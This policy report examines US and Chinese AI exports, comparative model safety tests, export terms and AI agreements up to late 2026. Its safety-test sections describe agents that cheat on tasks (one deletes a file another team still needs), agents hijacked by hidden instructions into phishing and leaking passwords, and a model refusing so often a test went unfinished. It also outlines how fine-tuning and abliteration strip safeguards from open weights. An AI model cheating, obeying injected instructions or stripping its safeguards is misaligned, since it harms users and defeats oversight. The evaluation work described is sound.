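Some American experts expect China to sell the layers together. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department staff member, warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on cheap Chinese models and the infrastructure sold with them. This could happen if China's chip production grows, but its chip shortage limits what it can offer abroad for now.

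It may help safety that Chinese models run on American servers. When a customer uses DeepSeek through Amazon, Amazon can filter requests, look for signs of misuse and close the customer's account. The US government could require American cloud companies to take these steps for every powerful model they offer, whoever made it. Such a rule would be harder to apply to customers who rent only the chips and install their own software, and it wouldn't cover a ministry that owns its machines. But it would rely more on the American lead in cloud services than on any lead in models.

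### Why developers choose Chinese models

Munga's main example is Sunflower, a language model for Ugandan languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but has used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can be trained to handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well.

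Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers rather than siding with China, and could switch if American companies offered something better. Sunflower's history is good evidence that they can, and that choosing a model commits no one to much. Its developer changed models for practical reasons, and it is hard to see why Uganda's government would then adopt American rules on AI, or why it would have adopted Chinese ones before.

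Price helps Chinese models, though they aren't always cheaper than American ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But in 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

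Reliable access also affects whose AI is used abroad. After Washington cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't withdraw.

### Safety tests of Chinese models

The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One safety test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

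CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email. Attackers can trick an agent by hiding instructions in a message. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to a customer who downloads the model, but not necessarily to someone who uses DeepSeek's app. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. When the department released the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI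 was "dangerous and shortsighted". The department's interest in the outcome is a reason to compare CAISI's numbers with other tests, though not to reject them.

Newer Chinese models have done better in some ways. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, both when testers made them plainly and when they added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood an automated search for new attacks longer than the other open-weight models in the test did, but not as long as the closed American models.

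GLM-5.2 did worse when requests didn't sound malicious. CAISI asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack in ten tasks, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

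The CAISI tests don't isolate the effect of a model's country of origin. CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their developers normally run, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, as a customer running them privately might. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between an American online service and a downloaded Chinese model. To find out whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, testers would need to compare open-weight models from both countries under the same conditions.

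The danger of a missing safeguard depends on what the model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps, so without their safeguards they would be more dangerous than Kimi K3.

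But Chinese models may not lag for long. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier.

### What Chinese developers publish

Anthropic found in 2025 that 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies published safety results. Z.ai published benchmark results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but CAISI notes that none covered safeguards, agent security or hacking ability.

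Two months later, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. One observer told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. The Reuters reporters, Baptista and Chen, noted that the wording of Z.ai's announcement resembled that of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for limiting access to its Mythos model.

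Two weeks is a short delay, and Z.ai did publish the weights. It may also have wanted good publicity or worried about how Chinese regulators would react. Even so, a Chinese developer seems to have adopted an American developer's safety practice without an American sale. If Anthropic influenced Z.ai, it probably did so by setting an example at the frontier.

### Differences among American models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another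 team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among them | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
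| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |

The best and worst models are both American, and every open-weight model falls between them. Open-weight models from the American company Nvidia did poorly, as did those from Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Google's results vary widely between models, so even knowing the company doesn't reliably predict how a model will do.

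The results are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but it can't account for a gap of 62 percentage points. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

The models rank differently in other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, while attackers nearly always succeeded within 15 attempts against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, one of Nvidia's open models. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition, where 11.4% of attempts against it worked, compared with 0.3% against the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

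A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government that bought from either company would probably get a model that rarely cheats. A government that bought any American model could end up with Grok 4.7, which cheated more than those seven. Governments would do better to require a specific test result from every seller, which they could do without favouring either country.

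### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, use separate software to check questions and answers, and watch for customers who misuse the service. Someone who downloads the model's weights gets only the trained refusals.

The trained refusals are easy to remove because they are part of the weights, which the user can change. The usual method is fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little more on examples where it complies with harmful requests. The Open-Weight Paradox cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes. In another method, abliteration, the user identifies the pattern of internal activity that appears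 when a model refuses, then edits the weights to suppress it.

For this reason, CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound. The results show how easily someone can misuse the model by typing requests, without altering it.

The 2024 experiment also worked on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and close the customer's account. When someone alters a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer doesn't find out.

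Safeguards on open-weight models still offer some protection. A school that downloads Gemma has no reason to remove the model's refusals, so they will keep protecting its pupils. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which gives an attacker less to recover. These measures work better against accidents and casual misuse than against a criminal group with some technical skill.

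### Exporting American open-weight models

If developers prefer open-weight models, American companies could win users by publishing better ones, as Sunflower's move to Gemma suggests. But the companies would give up most of the influence that foreign customers are supposed to bring, because they couldn't monitor those customers or cut them off.

A licence could preserve some of that influence. Moonshot uses its licence to make large hosting companies negotiate, and an American developer could use one to require them to keep safety filters on. Amazon would probably comply, since it has a legal department and a reputation to protect. A licence would do much less to restrain a foreign intelligence service or a criminal.

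The danger depends on how capable the published model is. An American model no more capable than Kimi K3 would add little risk, because anyone can already download Kimi K3. Ordinary users might be slightly safer if the American model replaced a Chinese one that had weaker refusals, but Nemotron's results show that an American open model won't necessarily have stronger refusals.

Publishing the weights of a much stronger model to win back users would be riskier. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 had to build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in, in 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Those models are closed, so their developers can still block such requests and ban users who make them. If an American company published the weights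 of a model that strong, anyone could remove its refusals and use it for hacking, whether or not their government bought American AI.

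## The conditions attached to AI exports

If buying American AI commits a country to safety norms, the commitments should appear in the terms of sale. American export documents since 2024 contain many conditions, but almost none concern safety itself, which means testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding against misuse and reporting incidents. The conditions are mainly of four other kinds. Chip security rules are meant to prevent chips from being stolen or resold. Know-your-customer checks require data centres to find out who is renting their computing power. Some terms exclude Chinese equipment, companies or models. Cybersecurity requirements protect data and model weights from hackers.

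| Terms | Chip security | Customer checks | Chinese suppliers | Cybersecurity | Safety proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement (2024) | Yes | Yes | Chinese equipment removed | Yes | General promise of "responsible" AI |
| Diffusion framework (January 2025, never enforced) | Yes | Yes | Plan to limit Chinese equipment | Yes | No |
| American AI Exports Program (2026) | Through export law | Through export law | Chinese companies and models barred | Yes | No |
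| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qatar deal (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | None announced | Remote access | None announced |

The table leaves out the companies' own terms of service, which do contain safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers from using their models to develop weapons. These rules place no requirements on the customer's government.

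### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose links to China had worried American officials. The companies also signed an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and to check who its customers were. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

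Microsoft said the agreement also covered the "responsible" development and use of AI. The companies have not published the full text, so it is hard to tell what that word requires.

A month later G42 signed the Seoul safety commitments, and in February 2025 it published a framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities. This is probably the best evidence in any of these deals that a buyer adopted its supplier's safety norms. However, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed developer in the same city, and the Chinese company now called Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, though neither had an agreement like G42's.

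### The diffusion framework

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide conditions on advanced chip exports through its AI Diffusion Framework. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the framework's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none, and every other country could buy limited numbers, subject to conditions.

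A company that wanted to build large data centres in middle-tier countries could apply to become a "verified end user". It had to give the Commerce Department a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in its data centres and supply chains. It also had to track its chips, regularly report their locations, and meet security standards similar to those the US government sets for its own sensitive cloud data. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

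The framework also restricted the export of model weights for the most capable closed models. This came close to a safety rule, because a developer cannot control stolen weights. But the framework did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities or to report harm the models caused.

Rhodium Group points out that the framework assumed Chinese companies could not offer other countries a competing product with fewer conditions. A week after the framework came out, DeepSeek released its R1 model with public weights. The assumption had already failed for models, though it still held for data centres because R1 did not give anyone more chips.

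Nobody found out whether buyers would have accepted the terms. The framework was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The formal repeal, which also removed the control on model weights, came only in November 2026, and until then exporters were unsure whether some parts still applied.

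### The Gulf deals

President Trump preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. In May 2025 he announced agreements to build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The deals were needed because the United States already required a licence to export advanced chips to both countries, as IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

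A year later Qatar got a much larger allowance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a plan to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "artificial intelligence".) Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. The department says the deal's rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks resemble those in its earlier deals in the region. Its Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

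The announcement includes security rules but does not mention testing models, preventing misuse or reporting incidents. The full agreement could cover these, but a government that had won such promises would have had good reason to announce them too.

Reserving two-thirds of the chips for American operators may improve safety more than any of the listed conditions, because those companies can monitor their customers and would probably bring their usual security practices to Qatar.

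### Frontier data centres abroad

Contract terms can reduce only some of the dangers of putting frontier AI in another country. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from Brookings, a Washington think tank that had funding from Google's charitable arm, describes four such dangers.

Spies or employees could steal model weights, sabotage the systems or tamper with them. Good security makes this harder wherever the data centre is. The host government could also use its own laws to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. A contract with the company offers limited protection against that, so Washington would need a promise from the host government.

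The host country could also gain leverage over the United States. American developers that had spent billions of dollars on data centres in the Gulf, and had come to rely on them, would be locked in and could not leave quickly in a diplomatic dispute.

Finally, someone could attack the data centre. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones caused structural damage, power cuts and flooding from fire sprinklers at three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. As Brookings notes, no agreement with the host country can guarantee a data centre's physical safety.

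The risks depend on what the data centre does. A data centre that handles users' queries works better near those users, whereas a company can train a model almost anywhere. Washington could therefore encourage American companies to serve customers from data centres in the Gulf while training their most capable models at home. Brookings has not yet recommended a policy, but it argues that the export terms should distinguish between kinds of work. The Qatar announcement does not distinguish between them.

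### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals covered a few rich countries that needed licences, but the American AI Exports Program is meant for other countries as well. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and the White House (2025) said its purpose was to reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, but in late October the department was still asking the public how it should work. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that the rollout had suffered delays and confusion.

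From 1 April to 30 June 2026, the department invited groups of companies to propose export packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each group, or consortium, to cover every layer of the AI stack, but did not require it to have a buyer yet. The government would put the approved packages on a menu for American officials to present to foreign governments and companies.

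An American company must lead each consortium. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A consortium can use another country's open-weight model if an American company deploys and supports it, but it can't use a Chinese one. Chinese companies can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in its own country. The French company Mistral, for example, could provide the model in a package for France.

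The department said it would consider four things when choosing packages:

1. whether the proposal follows the programme's rules;
2. whether it would advance the aims of the executive order;
3. national security, including export controls, who the users are and what they will do with the technology;
4. cybersecurity, including whether the package meets American standards or comparable ones.

Model safety is not among the criteria. A consortium does not have to test its model for dangerous abilities, show that the model refuses harmful requests, or promise to report incidents. The cybersecurity standards named in the call are mainly about protecting computer systems and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote them, has also published a framework for managing the risks of AI itself, including how to test models, but the call doesn't mention it. An official who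 cared about model safety could perhaps raise it under the national security criterion, which includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", but a company would have little reason to expect that.

The call also sets no requirements for the buyer's government, so Indonesia could buy a package without adopting any American rule. This is a large omission in a programme meant to spread American "governance models", and it leaves the programme well short of the bargain that Lu and Winter-Levy proposed.

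### From applications to approved packages

The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export program. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the internal estimate, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Former Commerce officials told Politico that they had expected far more. The applications came from sellers who wanted government help, so their number doesn't show how many countries wanted to buy.

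On 16 November 2026, about two months later than its timetable implied, the department approved the first 33 packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them. Salesforce, an American business software company, is offering AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, using its existing cloud system. It says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Approved consortia can get introductions to foreign governments, faster export licensing and referrals for federal loans, but the call guarantees none of these.

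In a second phase, which opened on 30 November, companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer. This will probably suit buyers better, but it gives up one advantage of complete packages. IAPS had pointed out that if American hardware runs only American models for agreed purposes, the chips are much less likely to be diverted or misused.

The government has enough money to ask more of foreign buyers. IAPS calculated in 2025 that the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, could lend about $100 billion more. In the earlier bargaining example, a subsidy could persuade a buyer to accept safety conditions it would otherwise refuse, but the programme offers subsidies without attaching such conditions.

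### Criticism of the programme

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should run the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This distinction affects the government's ability to secure safety conditions. The government gains nothing by helping Salesforce win a contract it would have won alone, but American support could change the decision of a buyer who would otherwise choose a Chinese company, and the government could ask for something in return. However, a buyer with a Chinese offer is also the most able to refuse conditions, so safety conditions would be hardest to obtain in the deals that matter most to American strategy.

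*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), published by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, gives two possible explanations for the programme. The more forgiving one is that Washington has no clear plan. Officials disagree about whether to promote or restrict exports, and the call for proposals gives little indication of which countries matter most. The more suspicious one is that the programme is a tool of trade policy. The United States could, for instance, let a country buy restricted technology only if it also bought American products at every other layer of the AI stack.

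The conditions would then serve to promote sales, which a European buyer might reasonably resent. GPPi advises European governments to decide which dependencies they can accept and which they should reduce. It adds that they are not the programme's main target, which is more likely to be markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Some European companies, including Nokia, Ericsson and SAP, have shown interest in joining as suppliers.

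The missing safety criteria pose less risk to Europe than to those other markets. An American model in a package for France must still comply with the EU AI Act, while a package for Kenya comes with whatever safeguards the seller chooses.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Pax Silica is a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Germany and the European Union signed in June. In August the State Department also started a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

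That month Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a separate "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, countries could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI camps. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Chinese camp had just gained a formal organization, China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Members of Pax Silica would get access to shared investment opportunities, while countries that joined the Chinese initiative would not. Only Kazakhstan, which has minerals that both sides want, belonged to both.

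It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter, so the episode is better evidence of Washington's intentions than of how other governments respond to an ultimatum.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, made the same demand in 2024, when G42 reached its agreement with Microsoft. She told the *New York Times* that nobody could be in both China's camp and America's on emerging technology. G42 chose America, but it urgently wanted Nvidia chips that no Chinese company could match. A government that mainly wants a cheap model for its schools has less reason to choose sides.

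As Stanciuc describes it, the draft requires countries to be loyal but not to adopt safety measures, so a country could comply without testing any models. The loyalty requirement might even make some safety norms harder to agree on, because a rule about frontier models needs both the United States and China, and countries that belong to both camps could help them agree.

### Two restrictions in 2026

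The United States interrupted its own supply twice in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest Mythos and Fable models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, later said the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe. If he is right, Washington was pursuing safety by withholding a product.

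On 25 June, while the models were still unavailable, the State Department announced an expansion of Pax Silica (Combs 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The timing was awkward because the US was promoting the benefits of relying on American technology to governments that had just lost access to the best American models.

The order clearly hurt American reliability, since allied businesses had no warning and no remedy, but how much is harder to say. Dozens of countries signed American AI statements that same month, but signing required little of them. It would be better evidence of the harm if a government moved a contract to another supplier, or kept an open-weight model in reserve, because of what happened in June. GPPi expects any American administration to keep using access to its best technology as both a reward and a threat while its lead lasts, and a sensible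 buyer would plan for that.

The November restriction on chips closed the gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

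The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting a large number of its chips to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though it bought the chips for another purpose. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days to get one.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a local company in Johor but can supply an American competitor there without one.

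This hurts reliability in some ways. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department imposed the rule without first asking for comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said this had never happened with one of the bureau's rules. Singapore was on the list even though it had signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres.

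In other ways the November rule is a better model than the June order. It has a stated threshold and a deadline, allows licences, and does not cut off ordinary customers overnight.

The rule may already have encouraged one buyer, Malaysia, to consider a new law. The South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) says that on 12 November, as news of American plans was circulating, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips. A regulator that knew where Malaysia's chips were and who was using them would be useful for almost any future safety agreement on computing power. The bureau also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips, so it used the leverage of a large market as well as that of a supplier.

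Malaysia has not passed the law, though, and the American concern behind it is China, not unsafe AI. The November rule limits who can use the chips but does not address a trusted company using them to train a dangerous model.

### Chinese terms

Comparable documents from China are scarce, because Chinese companies and the governments that buy from them rarely publish their contracts. The best evidence comes from loans. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn et al., 2021) examines 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and 24 governments. Many bound the borrower to secrecy. Contracts from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with Beijing as a default, so a loan could carry a political condition even if it demanded no reforms. The contracts predate the current AI boom and hardly any concern AI, so they show only how Chinese lenders tend to write terms.

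The licences for Chinese open-weight models are public. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use and several kinds of harm to people. DeepSeek dropped these conditions as its models became popular. A month after V3, it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, and it then used the same licence for newer versions of V3.

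Meta's Llama licence has a similar list of banned uses, so American open-weight models have sometimes come with more conditions than Chinese ones. The conditions set by the two governments differ less than advocates of American exports suggest. Washington asks for secure chips, known customers and less Chinese equipment, while Beijing's known terms concern secrecy, repayment and diplomatic relations. Neither is known to have made a foreign government require safety tests in exchange for AI.

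## AI safety agreements made since 2023

Governments and companies have made most of their promises about dangerous AI at summits rather than in export contracts. If those promises depended on foreign deployment, countries that buy a supplier's AI should have made them sooner than other countries or kept them better.

| Agreement | Who agreed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
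| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too risky |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | US and China | That humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | To make AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | To cooperate voluntarily on the uses and benefits of AI |
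| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 founding countries | To set up a body for AI cooperation and governance |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | US and China | To alert each other to AI incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | US and China, by the American account | To keep humans involved in military decisions |

None of them legally obliges anyone to test a model.

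### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain organised the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, although it had few foreign customers for its own AI. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians because China was building advanced models. In the summit's declaration, the signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no obligations on them, but it led to a shared scientific report on AI risks, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

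Companies promised more in Seoul six months later. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By March 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with such a framework. They were nine of the 11 American signatories and three of the six from countries other than the US and China. None of the three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) was among them.

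Nationality seems to affect whether companies publish safety frameworks, but American chip supply doesn't explain much. G42 in Abu Dhabi, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada had published frameworks, while Mistral, Samsung and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not, and all six companies come from countries that buy American chips. The largest American developers had also written their policies before the Seoul summit. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, although no American sale required them to.

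In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety information, which it published only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had not agreed on anyone to settle such disputes.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was a better test of whether countries follow their technology supplier in diplomacy. The United States refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Germany relied heavily on American technology but still signed, alongside China. They risked little by signing, and the statement contained hardly anything about dangerous capabilities, so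 their decision is evidence about diplomatic loyalty more than about safety.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the summit declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits. The United States had resumed endorsing these declarations mainly because this one committed it to so little. At the same summit, American officials promoted the AI Exports Program, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

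### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is set for Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules. Governments use the dialogue to exchange views.

Even so, the United States objected to the panel, and when the Assembly voted on its members in February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. The 117 countries in favor included American allies in Europe and Asia, as well as China, Russia and many developing countries. If American technology were winning diplomatic support on AI, more countries should have voted with the United States.

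However, a government might side with its supplier only when it has something to lose. No country risked its supply of Nvidia chips by voting for a panel of scientists. A vote on inspecting American data centres would put more pressure on countries that buy those chips.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes the Lima affirmation as the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI up to then.

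Neither country was selling the other nuclear weapons or the AI to run them, so foreign deployment can't explain the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest a simpler explanation, that each government already thought human control was a good idea. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Compliance is therefore likely, although nobody outside the two militaries can check it, and it would be little evidence of whether either government would accept a rule it disliked.

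The talks then stopped for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch in Geneva, where they say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society says the American delegates were instead generalists from the White House and the State Department, and that the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

### The 2026 summits

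Talks resumed after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Mythos helped bring Beijing to the talks even though no Chinese institution was among the organisations that Anthropic allowed to use it to fix their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

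President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not say what it would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador to Washington had hinted at a broader agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy. Asia Society notes that Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

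Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. The US and Chinese governments signed nothing on AI in the meantime, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

On 16 September Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days later and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

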